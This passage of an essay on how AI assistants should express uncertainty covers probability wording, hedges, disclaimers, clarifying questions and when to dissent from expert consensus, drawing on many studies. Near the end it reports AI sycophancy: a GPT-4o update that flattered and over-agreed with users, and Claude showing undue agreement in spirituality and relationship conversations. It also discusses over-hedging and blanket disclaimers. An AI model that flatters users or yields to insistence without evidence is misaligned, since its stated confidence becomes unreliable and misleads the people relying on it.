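### "70% likely to happen" and "70% sure I'm right"

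A probability also needs a clear event and a time period. Kent cited an estimate that Fidel Castro was unlikely to try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane before November 1965, by which the analysts would have meant a chance of about one in four. Without the date, readers could agree on the odds and still disagree about what the analysts had predicted. The panel's statement that a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation was very unlikely left the event unclear, since readers could differ over what counts as large or abrupt.

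An assistant must also make clear whether the uncertainty is about the world or about its own answer, because the user should respond differently to each. "There is a 70% chance of rain on Saturday" describes the weather. Nobody can look up the outcome on Friday, so the user should pack an umbrella. "I'm 70% sure the treaty was signed in 1848" describes the assistant's knowledge, and the user should check the date in a reference book.

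The distinction is not exact. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that forecasts usually reflect gaps in knowledge as well as chance. A better weather model might change a forecast probability from 70% to 90%.

Both kinds of uncertainty can affect one answer. Suppose an assistant reports a 70% chance of rain but is only 80% sure that it has found the forecast for the right town. If it has the wrong town, assume that the chance of rain is 30%. The overall chance is then

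$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$$

Telling the user "62%" would be correct but unhelpful, because it hides a doubt about which Newport they mean, which they could resolve in seconds. It would be better to say "The forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, but please check that I have the right Newport."

### Two answers, rewritten

Suppose someone planning an outdoor wedding in Leeds asks whether it will rain, and the forecast gives a 70% chance. A poor reply would be, "There's a realistic possibility of rain this weekend, although it's not certain." A better one would be, "Rain is likely in Leeds between 2 and 5 pm on Saturday, with a chance of about 70%. It stays dry on about 3 in 10 days with a forecast like this."

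The revised reply uses "likely" instead of "realistic possibility" because readers agree much more closely on what "likely" means, and the 70% narrows the meaning further. It drops "not certain" because that phrase draws attention to a dry day when rain is more probable. It gives the place and hours because a wet Sunday would make the original reply true without affecting the wedding. The frequency shows the couple what the number refers to and gives them less reason to think the forecast was wrong if Saturday is dry.

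Suppose the same person asks what it will cost to cure damp in an old house, and the assistant has only a rough idea. (The figures are invented.) A poor reply would be: "It will likely cost £7,850." A better one would be: "My best guess is about £8,000, but it could easily be anywhere from £3,000 to £15,000. I expect the cost to fall in that range for about 8 in 10 houses like yours. I don't know what is causing the damp, and a survey would narrow the range."

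A probability suits an event that either happens or doesn't, but an unknown amount usually needs a range (Teigen, 2022, *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*). The word "likely" is especially misleading with amounts. *What is a "likely" amount?* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022) found that people call the most typical value likely even when its probability is low. For example, a bill near £8,000 may be the most common outcome and still occur only one time in six.

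Rounding £7,850 to £8,000 avoids implying precision that the assistant doesn't have. The range gives the owner a figure to budget for in a bad case and, judging by the earlier experiments, should do little harm to trust when given with a central estimate. The assistant includes "8 in 10" because a range alone could be meant to cover half of all cases or nearly all of them. Naming the cause of the uncertainty follows another recommendation by Budescu and colleagues and tells the owner what to do next.

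If the assistant has no basis for a figure like "8 in 10", it should leave it out. It could describe scenarios instead, such as a repair bill of a few hundred pounds if a gutter is leaking, or many thousands if the walls need rebuilding. In *Theories of Uncertainty Communication*, Lammers, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) recommend scenarios when nobody can put meaningful probabilities on the outcomes. They reviewed 413 experimental studies and found little research on this kind of uncertainty, so the advice rests more on reasoning than on tests.

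### Speech, short replies and less numerate readers

A short written reply can use "likely (about 70%)". A spoken reply should be simpler, because a listener can't look back at a range or open a table. The assistant can give one word and one number, as in "Rain is likely, about seven chances in ten", and explain more if asked. It should also name the day, because a listener who misses the time period may remember only the odds.

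For people with little numerical training, the safest choice is probably to state both outcomes as whole numbers out of ten or a hundred, as in "Out of 10 days like this, about 7 are wet and 3 are dry." Negative phrases, especially double negatives, are worth avoiding. Petridis and colleagues cite research in which people translated negative wording into numbers less precisely, and Wintle and colleagues found the same in a broader sample of the public.

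There is little evidence on less numerate readers. Of the 21 studies that Vogel and colleagues combined, 11 used students and only one asked patients. The participants in the climate experiment came from a university, and those in Kucharski's quiz had volunteered to put numbers on words. Developers who want to know how less numerate users understand "about 7 in 10" will have to ask those users directly.

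## Which hedges help the reader?

A hedge gives the reader information only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a reader knows the odds that an answer is wrong, meaning the number of wrong answers for each right one. Seeing a hedge should multiply those odds by how much more often the assistant hedges when it is wrong:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{hedge})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{hedge})}=\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}\times\frac{P(\text{hedge}\mid\text{wrong})}{P(\text{hedge}\mid\text{right})}$$

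*Wrong with Confidence* reports how often five models, including Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b, hedged factual answers without being asked to. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged answers and about 44% overall. The hedges therefore gave readers some useful information, but three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

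The same ratio is less useful in a more accurate assistant. If only 10% of its answers were wrong, about 20% of its hedged answers would be wrong, so about four out of five hedges would be on correct answers. Hedging every answer gives a ratio of one and doesn't help the reader decide which answers to check.

### Standing disclaimers

A notice such as "I am an AI and not qualified to give medical advice" is usually one of these uninformative hedges. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 patient questions to models released between 2022 and early 2025. The share of answers with such a notice fell from 26.3% for the single 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. The researchers consider this dangerous because patients may mistake a fluent answer for a clinician's advice. They want a disclaimer in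 every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is.

The older disclaimers were a poor guide to risk, though. The 2022 model, GPT-3.5, included one in 81% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can poison someone. Sharma and colleagues suggest that company policies on emotionally sensitive topics may partly explain such patterns. They counted phrases but didn't measure what readers did, so their results don't show that losing the disclaimers hurt anyone.

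Warnings that protect the developer from blame tend to depend on the topic, however strong the evidence for a particular answer. One way to recognise them is to ask whether they would disappear if the answer were certain. "I'm not a doctor" would still appear, but there would be no need for "I'm not sure this dose applies to children", which a parent can use to see what to check when the answer is uncertain.

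Experiments disagree about whether standing disclaimers work. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI, some with a disclaimer. Trust was high overall (3.94 out of 5), and some people took the disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest and knew its limits. But this is weak evidence, because people rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5 for paragraphs that had no disclaimer, and between 3.23 and 3.40 for those that did.

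A larger experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave a better result. In it, 400 people answered two hard logic questions and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was equally likely to be good or bad, and answered again. The table covers logic questions on which the advice contradicted their first answer.

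| How the advice appeared | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| As usual | 66% | 56% |
| With a standing disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% |

Only the disclaimer reduced overreliance without also making people reject more correct advice. It may have helped that the disclaimer told people to verify the information and adapt it to their own problem. However, the improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), came from one of many comparisons, and did not appear in the estimates. Nobody saw the disclaimer more than four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that its effect may fade as people get used to it.

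### What to put in a hedge

A hedge is more useful when it identifies the doubtful claim and gives the reason for the doubt, because different reasons call for different responses. The examples in the table are invented.

| Reason for the doubt | Possible wording | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts about the user | "This depends on whether you rent or own." | Supply the fact |
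| Thin evidence | "Only two small trials have tested this." | Choose an option that is safe either way |
| Conflicting sources | "The maker promises ten years, but repairers report about six." | Compare how each source got its figure |
| A limit of the model | "I can't see today's timetable." | Look at the timetable |

The assistant has to judge how much a doubt matters to the reader. If a traveller will catch the 9:00 train whether the journey takes 50 minutes or 55, a hedge on the journey time only adds clutter. If the traveller has a tight connection, the assistant should state the same doubt first and say where to find live arrival times.

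In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such details help people check long answers. They first watched 12 regular users of language models read long texts and talk through their doubts. The readers wanted to know why a passage was uncertain and which passages to check first. They were willing to leave a doubt unresolved if it mattered little or would take too long to settle.

Mei and colleagues then built a tool, U-Lens, that marks doubtful words, sentences and connections between statements. It ranks them, explains what might be wrong and suggests a way to check. In the experiment, 18 people each reviewed one text with U-Lens and another with a label on every sentence showing low, medium or high support. They could make five checks on each text before passing it to an imaginary teammate.

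With U-Lens, people finished in 22 minutes, compared with 29 with the labels, and they wasted an average of 0.13 of their five checks on passages without errors, compared with 1.75. Both displays estimated confidence in individual statements the same way, so the gain probably came largely from U-Lens's finer marking, ranking and explanations. People judged the checked passages correctly 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, a difference that could be due to chance.

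The marking led some people to stop reading the unmarked text carefully. One said that if an error appeared in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Eight of the 18 people found the explanations too long or repetitive. A short reason for the doubt, with more detail on request, would probably suit them better.

### Two medical answers, rewritten

Suppose someone with a sore back asks whether they can take ibuprofen and paracetamol together. An over-hedged reply would be: "I'm only an AI and can't give medical advice. Some people may be able to take these together, but there could be risks. Always consult a healthcare professional before taking any medication."

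A better answer would be, "Yes, most adults can take paracetamol and ibuprofen together at the doses on the packets. Ask a pharmacist before taking ibuprofen if you are pregnant, take a blood thinner, have asthma, or have had a stomach ulcer or kidney or heart problems. The leaflet has the full list. Many cold remedies also contain paracetamol, so don't take one as well."

"Most adults can" replaces "some people may be able to", which made a common combination sound unusual. The remaining doubt comes from missing facts about the reader, so the revised answer lists the facts that matter. Now only readers with one of the listed conditions need to see a pharmacist, and the others can treat their pain right away. A list can falsely reassure people whose condition isn't on it, so the answer also mentions the leaflet. The advice about cold remedies has no hedge because nobody seriously disputes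 that too much paracetamol can damage the liver.

Suppose someone asks whether vitamin D prevents colds. An overconfident reply would be: "Yes. Vitamin D boosts your immune system, so a high daily dose will keep you free of colds this winter."

A better one would be: "It probably won't protect you much against colds. When researchers combine the trials, the effect looks small and may be zero. A standard 10 micrograms a day is still sensible for your bones in a British winter. You shouldn't take more than 100 micrograms a day unless a doctor advises it."

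Here the hedge covers only the claim about colds. The reader learns from the mention of trials why that claim is uncertain and that another web search is unlikely to settle it. The revision drops the line about the immune system because it sounds like evidence but doesn't show that supplements prevent colds. It also replaces "a high daily dose" with the upper limit because that phrase was the part of the original reply most likely to hurt someone.

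### Asking a question instead

If the doubt comes from a missing fact about the user, the assistant can ask for it. In *Wrong with Confidence*, researchers removed a key detail from each of 142 questions, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing detail or declined on only 34% of these prompts. When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the complete questions. Only 5.7% of those answers stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing.

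Models in the puzzle game described earlier also asked few questions. When Poelitz and colleagues replayed the recorded instructions to newer models, GPT-5 asked for clarification 16.7% of the time and GPT-5.5 6.2% of the time. GPT-5 asked about twice as often when the original AI had picked the wrong piece as when it had picked the right one (22% against 11%), so its questions were about as well targeted as the hedges in the factual tests.

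People seem to like assistants that ask questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) compared an ordinary health assistant with one that asked specific questions in 96% of conversations. People preferred the second assistant, although conversations with it tended to be longer. It showed its current answer in a column beside the questions, so people could get some help before replying.

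But questions can make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment, with three firm requirements per decision. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received one recommendation that met all the requirements and two that each broke one.

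People who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, though they did not trust the assistant more in general. They spent 55 seconds reading each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for people who did not answer questions. They accepted 76% of the correct recommendations unchanged, compared with 61% in the other group, partly because these now fitted their preferences. But they also accepted 52% of the faulty ones, compared with 39%.

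The effect was strongest for topics the questions had covered. For example, an assistant might ask whether the user wants to install a lock themselves, then recommend a suitable lock that arrives after the deadline. People accepted 60% of recommendations with this kind of error, compared with 43% when the error was in a part of the decision the assistant had not asked about. They may have felt that the part it had asked about was settled because the assistant had followed their preference.

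The experiment leaves out the main benefit of a question, that the answer can prevent a mistake, because the researchers planted the same number of errors in both groups. Going by the acceptance rates, questions would have to prevent about a quarter of errors to keep the number of accepted errors from rising. In *Wrong with Confidence*, supplying the missing detail reduced the error rate by about that much, from 52% to 39%. The tasks were very different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a question is worth asking only if it removes a real doubt.

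Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants show which requirements they have checked, and recheck the parts they asked about. When the doubt is small, stating the assumption may be enough, as in "I'm assuming you mean Newport in Wales", so that the user can correct it without an extra exchange.

### Pointing to a source

A source lets readers check a claim, but it can also reassure those who never open it. Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, cite earlier research in which even irrelevant citations raised trust. In their own pilot, six people saw answers to trivia questions, each with a link to a source that either matched the answer or was unrelated to it. They opened 70% of the sources when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% when it didn't. After opening a source, they accepted 58% of answers with a matching source and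 16% of those with an unrelated one.

This suggests that a hedge and a source work well together, but the pilot is too small to establish it. Its figures also imply that when people did not open the source, they accepted 99% of answers with an unrelated source and only 62% of those with a matching one. They had no way of telling the two apart, so the gap is hard to explain.

Zheng and colleagues cite a study in which sources helped people reject wrong answers, although people also became less willing to ask follow-up questions. A link is probably most useful when the assistant attaches it to the doubtful claim and explains what to look for, such as "the dose for children is in section 3 of the leaflet".

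### Leaving doubtful details out

If a detail is likely to be wrong, the assistant could drop it. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested this with 148 of their colleagues at IBM. Participants read ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people, in which 43% of the facts were wrong, and then judged whether a statement about the person was correct. They could open the person's Wikipedia page.

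| Version of the biography | Trust in the system (1 to 5) | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.22 | 78% |
| Doubtful facts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% |
| Reliable facts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% |
| Doubtful facts removed | 3.87 | 86% |
| Doubtful facts made vague | 3.87 | 90% |

Removing doubtful facts or making them vague led to more correct judgments than highlighting them did. In the vague version, "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s". Either change also led to more correct judgments than the original text, but this difference was not statistically significant. Readers trusted the text more after either change, and this trust was justified because the text was more accurate.

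The researchers assumed that the system could identify every error. Human annotators had labelled each fact, and they corrected the vague versions by hand. A real assistant would sometimes delete true facts and keep false ones, and readers can't check a fact they never see. Do and Geyer say their findings don't apply to high-stakes decisions that need human oversight. A biography loses little without an uncertain date, but a patient may want to know about a possible side effect even if the evidence for it is weak.

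### When "I don't know" serves the reader

Abstention makes sense when people would do better without the assistant's answer. The medical search experiment described earlier allows a rough estimate of when that is. Compared with having no AI, an unhedged reply raised people's accuracy by 10.6 points when it was right and lowered it by 31.7 when it was wrong. If $p$ is the chance that the AI is right, answering helps on average when

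$$10.6\,p > 31.7\,(1-p)$$

which means when $p$ is above about 75%. With first-person hedges on half the replies, the same calculation gives about 58%. A hedge can therefore make some answers worth giving that would do more harm than good without one.

These thresholds apply only to similar questions and to people who can look things up, as nearly everyone without the AI did. Even a fairly unreliable answer may help someone who has no search engine or doctor. The threshold should be higher if a wrong answer could cause serious injury, and lower if the user only wants ideas to explore.

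An assistant rarely has to decline a whole question. Do and Geyer cite a study in which people found a refusal less frustrating when it offered help with something related. For example, an assistant that can't determine whether a mushroom is edible can still explain how to contact a local expert, and it should tell the user not to eat the mushroom in the meantime.

### How much caution is too much?

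People who want more caution worry most about users who can't judge an answer for themselves. Sharma and colleagues raise this concern about patients. The strongest support comes from the experiments described earlier, in which people followed confident wrong answers even when they might have found the right ones on their own. In the pilot for the clarifying-question study, only one of 21 people spotted a planted factual error, even though the sources were available.

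Others worry that too much hedging deprives people of useful help. In the puzzle game, misplaced hedges made people reject correct moves. In the betting game, scores that were too low hurt people's results nearly as much as scores that were too high. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, highlighting uncertain words also seemed to make people reject more correct advice, though that difference could be due to chance.

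There is less evidence that constant hedging teaches people to ignore warnings. Todkar found that reported influence was almost the same with a banner above AI text as without one (3.11 against 3.12). The idea is plausible, since people get used to other kinds of alarms, but none of these experiments followed people over weeks of using an assistant.

How much an assistant should hedge depends partly on how well it can tell when it is wrong. Poelitz and colleagues calculated that if models hedged whenever their reported uncertainty was above its median, they would hedge on 57% to 68% of wrong moves but also on 41% to 48% of right ones. If an assistant that is right 90% of the time hedged at these rates, about seven in eight of its hedges would be on right answers.

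Even such a hedge may be worthwhile if checking is quick and a mistake would be serious. A one-in-eight chance of error justifies spending two minutes checking the leaflet before giving a child medicine, but probably not checking a film's release date before mentioning it at dinner. If the parent has no leaflet and can't reach a pharmacist, "I'm not sure about this dose" is little help on its own. The assistant should also tell them what is safe to do in the meantime and which symptoms mean they should call an ambulance.

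## How should an assistant disagree with expert consensus?

When an assistant is fairly sure of an answer that most experts reject, it should report both what the experts think and what its own analysis suggests, because leaving out either can mislead. How it should report them depends on whether the experts really agree with one another and whether the official advice still reflects what they think.

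### Four situations that call for different answers

Often experts agree with each other and the assistant agrees with them, as on whether smoking causes lung cancer. It should then give the answer without hedging. Its agreement adds little evidence, because it learned the subject largely from what those experts wrote. Saying "I've looked into it, and I agree with the doctors" would wrongly suggest that it had independent evidence.

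Experts disagree on some questions, such as how many jobs a large rise in the minimum wage would eliminate. The assistant can say which side it finds more convincing, but it should first say that experts are split and explain what they disagree about. If it gives only its own best guess, the reader will not know that many specialists would have given a different one.

An official position can also lag behind the evidence. In March 2020 the World Health Organization posted "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne." That July, 239 scientists backed an open letter arguing that the virus could spread through the air indoors, but the organization did not clearly say so in its public guidance until spring 2021. An assistant that told a choir in autumn 2020 that the virus spreads through the air of a rehearsal room would have gone beyond the official guidance but agreed with many specialists. In such cases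 an assistant should say when the official body last reviewed the question and what researchers have found since.

The hardest case is when an assistant's own analysis contradicts a real and current consensus. The assistant can easily mistake this for one of the other situations, because a handful of dissenting papers can make a field look divided, and an old guideline can look out of date even though specialists still agree with it. Before dissenting, the assistant should check what specialists outside the official body have written recently. If they agree with the official body, the assistant should tell the reader that it is alone in its view.

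### What people take from consensus and dissent

Telling people what experts agree on changes their perception of expert opinion much more than their own beliefs. Većkalov and colleagues (2024) tested this on 10,527 people in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. Participants first estimated the share of climate scientists who agree that humans are changing the climate, answering roughly 85% on average. Some then read the correct figure, 97%.

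The message made people's estimates of the consensus more accurate (*d* = 0.47). A random person who had read it would estimate the consensus more accurately than a random person who hadn't about 63% of the time. The message changed people's own beliefs about climate change much less (*d* between 0.06 and 0.10) and had no direct effect on their support for public action. A longer version, which added that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis, worked no better.

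Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the message worked better on people with less trust in climate scientists. It also worked better on people with right-leaning views. Both groups tended to start with less accurate estimates. This is encouraging for an assistant that has to serve people of all political views. But the participants were volunteers recruited online, and two-thirds had a university degree, so the exact figures may not apply to the general public.

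*When fairness is flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2022) reports three experiments on climate change in which people who read a contrarian view thought experts agreed less, even if they also read the consensus view. The contrarian's level of expertise made no difference. Journalists call it false balance when two sides get equal space although nearly all the evidence supports one of them.

When an assistant disagrees with expert consensus, a reader may think the experts are split, even if the assistant is the only dissenter. Adding "I'm not an expert" may not prevent this, since the contrarian's expertise didn't matter in the experiments.

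Imundo and Rapp found that people gave the contrarian view less weight if they afterwards read a statement stressing the broader consensus. David Rapp told Northwestern University (2022) that people who are reminded of the consensus "take that up and they use it". Skeptical Science's *Reasons to avoid false balance and fake debates* recommends that journalists use such weight-of-evidence statements because these acknowledge more than one side without making the sides look equal. An assistant could write, "A few researchers think the effect is real, but nearly all the large trials have found nothing."

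The tobacco industry exploited the effect of dissent for decades. It only had to make a settled question look open, and didn't need to prove that cigarettes were safe. In 1954 American cigarette makers ran a statement in more than 400 newspapers claiming that there was "no agreement among the authorities" about the cause of lung cancer. In 1969 an internal memo at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson summarized the strategy as "Doubt is our product," five years after the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men.

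An assistant can do the same damage by accident. It can also pass on manufactured doubt, for example if an industry pays for many weak studies and the assistant counts papers without checking who funded them or how good they are.

### Why an assistant should usually defer

An expert consensus draws on the work of many people who have run different experiments and looked for mistakes in one another's results. Some of what they know is never published, such as how patients do on a drug years after the trial ended. An assistant that disagrees with them has usually seen only part of their evidence.

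Even a very accurate assistant will usually be wrong when it disagrees with a strong consensus. Take a yes-or-no question, so that exactly one side is right whenever they disagree. If the consensus is right with probability $c$, the assistant is right with probability $m$, and their errors are independent, the odds that the assistant is right when they disagree are

$$\frac{P(\text{assistant right}\mid\text{disagree})}{P(\text{consensus right}\mid\text{disagree})}=\frac{m/(1-m)}{c/(1-c)}$$

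The table applies this to some invented figures. The same formula works for a single expert if $c$ is that expert's accuracy.

| The assistant disagrees with | They are right | The assistant is right | Chance that the assistant is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong consensus | 99% | 95% | 16% |
| A strong consensus | 99% | 98% | 33% |
| One expert's unchecked calculation | 90% | 98% | 84% |

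The first two rows probably overestimate the assistant. When a whole field is wrong, the textbooks and papers the assistant learned from contain the mistake, so the assistant is likely to repeat it. That leaves fewer cases in which the experts are wrong and the assistant is right.

Models also make mistakes that they don't notice. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Without web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rejected two of the problems as impossible to solve, but it solved both when it could search the web. The researchers ran each test only once, so chance may have played a part, but the result is a good reason for an assistant to look a question up before telling anyone that the experts are wrong.

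Looking things up or running code won't catch every error, because a model that has misunderstood the question can correctly carry out the wrong calculation. *PHYRD* (2026), another test of models on theoretical physics, found that tools greatly reduced calculation errors but left conceptual errors at about the same level.

Another worry is that an assistant with a mistaken theory may give it to everyone who asks. A doctor with the same theory misleads some patients, while other doctors in the same town give better advice. In the physics tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 drew the same wrong conclusion about how fast an infinite series converges both with and without web access. Asking a different company's model is a weak safeguard, since models can share mistakes. On a four-dimensional problem, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight model GLM 5.3 both used formulas that hold only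 in five dimensions.

### Why it should sometimes speak up

The most basic reason for an assistant to voice its disagreement is honesty. If its own estimate is 60% and it reports the experts' 95% as its own, its stated confidence no longer matches its model confidence. Silence also makes the assistant less useful, because if it always repeats the official answer, whether or not it has found a problem, a user can learn nothing from its agreement.

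Official bodies have also given harmful advice. In 2000, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents not to give peanuts to children at high risk of allergies until age three. It withdrew the advice in 2008 for lack of evidence. In a trial published in 2015, researchers gave peanut products to some high-risk babies and kept them from others. At age five, 3.2% of the first group were allergic to peanuts, compared with 17.2% of the second.

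An assistant answering parents in 2005 could have told them that little evidence supported the advice, even though it could not have known how the trial would turn out. This modest dissent is easier to justify than a confident claim that the opposite of the experts' advice is right.

The newest argument for voicing disagreement is that models have been right when experts were wrong. With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 physics problems, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several of these 49 answers wrong. When they checked with the experts who had written the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer. If Astra had deferred to the experts, those errors might have gone unnoticed.

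An audit of existing physics tests found the same thing on a larger scale. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined 98 expert-written questions on which a model had been marked wrong. The error was in the question or its official answer in 86 cases, in the grading in four, and in the model's answer in only eight. The reviewers also found errors in 30 of a separate set of 50 questions on the physics of materials.

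These results don't show that models can overrule a scientific consensus. The experts' solutions in *TheoPhysEval* were unpublished, so other researchers in their fields had not had a chance to check them, and they belong in the bottom row of the table. The 98 audited questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, which kept only questions that earlier models had failed. Questions with wrong official answers pass that filter easily, so the set contains unusually many of them.

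The physics disagreements were also easy to settle, because an expert could redo the calculation. Questions such as whether a drug helps older patients may take years of new data to settle. An assistant therefore has the strongest case for dissent when it can point to something a specialist could check in an afternoon, such as an arithmetic slip or a study the guideline missed. If it says only that it weighed the literature and came to a different view, the specialist has nothing to check.

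The arguments for deferring to experts and for voicing disagreement can both be right if the assistant separates what it believes from what it advises. Its estimate should lean heavily on the consensus but need not match it, and it should report any gap large enough to matter to the user. Its advice should depend on which mistake would do more harm. For someone who can't check the assistant's analysis, that will usually mean following the experts for now. But if the assistant suspects that a standard dose is dangerous, it should suggest calling the pharmacist before taking the next tablet, because an unnecessary call would do almost no harm.

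### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, covers some of this. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from mistakes such as a wrong medication dose. OpenAI wants the model to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. On disputed questions, the model should explain how much support each view has and give each view attention in proportion to that support, which is close to a weight-of-evidence statement.

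OpenAI has since revised the document, clarifying in August 2026 how models should handle false or unsupported premises and adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that it groups the guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America (2026) summarises that value as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about".

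Under the new text, models should also avoid taking decisions away from people. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may raise considerations the user has overlooked, but the choice remains the user's. The passage is about people's goals rather than scientific facts, but the same approach suits an assistant that disagrees with expert consensus, which can explain its disagreement and let the user decide.

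Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), asks Claude to be calibrated and open about how confident it is. On dissent, it goes further than OpenAI's text, because it says that seeking the truth can require disagreeing with experts, and that this can take courage. It asks Claude to keep its opinions on divisive political and moral questions to itself by default, but says that this reticence is no excuse for false balance, and that Claude should speak plainly when the evidence is clear.

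Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules for action, and the constitution as more concerned with character. A rule such as giving each view attention in proportion to its support is easier to test than an appeal to courage. An appeal to courage covers cases that nobody wrote a rule for, but it could also encourage a model to mistake its own errors for brave dissent. Going by the odds in the table, a model that disagrees with a strong consensus is more often mistaken than right.

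Both documents are only statements of intent. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its released models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In March 2026 the company introduced tests of how well its models follow the spec, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026).

### A dissenting answer

Suppose a 71-year-old who takes Velmora, an invented drug for preventing migraines, asks an assistant whether it really works at that age. The specialists say yes. The assistant has read the trials and has doubts. It could reply:

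> Most headache specialists are fairly sure Velmora works for people over 65, and the main guidelines recommend it at any age. I'm less sure, and would put the chance that it works in your age group at about 65%. The guidelines rely on two trials with 1,900 patients, but only 84 were over 65, and among them it did barely better than a dummy pill. A group that small could easily fail to show a real benefit, and specialists have also treated many older patients whose results I can't see. A trial in people over 65 should report next year, and a clear benefit there would change my mind. It's best to keep taking Velmora for now, because stopping suddenly can bring on worse headaches. If you note down your migraine days, you and your doctor can judge at your next review whether it is helping you.

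An assistant that disagrees with expert consensus should first state the consensus and how firm it is, so that readers don't mistake its doubt for disagreement among the experts. It can then mark the doubt as its own, for example by saying "I'm less sure than they are."

The assistant's estimate of 65% already gives the specialists a good deal of weight. It might have said 40% based on the 84 patients alone, but it moved towards the specialists' estimate because they know about those patients and still recommend the drug, probably for good reasons. Reporting 40% as its overall view would ignore the specialists' judgment, and reporting 95% would hide the assistant's doubt. If the reader asks, the assistant can give both the 40% and the 65% and explain why they differ.

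The reason for the gap is specific enough that a doctor can check it by counting the older patients in the trial reports. The doctor may also know of a later study that the assistant missed. If the assistant names the trial that would change its mind, the reader knows when to ask again. Looking for such a trial also helps the assistant test its own view. If it can't think of any result that would change its mind, its dissent probably doesn't rest on evidence.

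The assistant gives the same advice as the specialists even though its estimate differs from theirs, because stopping a drug that works could hurt the patient, while a few more months on one that doesn't would probably do less harm. The migraine diary may also matter more than the argument about the trials, since the patient needs to know whether the drug works for them.

If the assistant had put the chance at 90% where specialists would say 95%, it should have given the specialists' view. A gap that small wouldn't affect what the patient does, and mentioning it could make the experts look divided.

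### Evidence should move the estimate, and insistence should not

Users will often push back on an answer like this. Suppose the patient replies that there was a third trial, in Japan, with 300 people over 65. The assistant should look it up. If the trial exists and found a benefit, and such a result is twice as likely if the drug works in older people as if it doesn't, the odds double:

$$\frac{0.65}{0.35}\times 2\approx 3.7$$

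The estimate rises from 65% to about 79%, and the assistant should say that the Japanese trial is the reason.

Now suppose the patient instead writes, "You're wrong. It works. Just admit it." People say this about as readily when they are wrong as when they are right, so it should barely change the estimate, and repeating it adds no further evidence. The assistant can acknowledge that the patient is worried or annoyed and explain its reasons again in other words, but its answer should still be 65%.

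An objection without evidence can still be a good reason to check again, because the assistant may have misread the question or a table. If it finds a mistake, it should correct the answer and say what the mistake was, so the user can see that the correction came from the check.

If an assistant gives in to pressure, its stated confidence is unreliable even when its first answers are well calibrated, because a user who wants to hear "95%" can keep asking until the assistant says it. People push hardest for the answers they want to be true, so the users most likely to be misled are those who already strongly believe an answer or have a plan that depends on it.

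Models do tell people what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users and agree with them too much. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Users tend to approve of agreement in the moment, so training on their immediate reactions can teach a model to give in when they disagree with it.

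The problem persisted a year later. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, quoted on Willison's weblog in May 2026, reported sycophancy (flattery or undue agreement) in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic described these two subjects as exceptions. Both offer few facts to check an answer against, and in a conversation about a relationship the assistant usually hears only one side. An assistant without evidence of its own has little basis for disagreeing with an insistent user, so on such subjects it helps to say early what it can't know, such as how the partner would describe the same argument.

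## Do models' words match their own confidence?

To check whether a model's wording matches its confidence, researchers must measure that confidence without relying on the wording. Several methods exist, and their results can differ widely for the same answer.

### How sure is a model?

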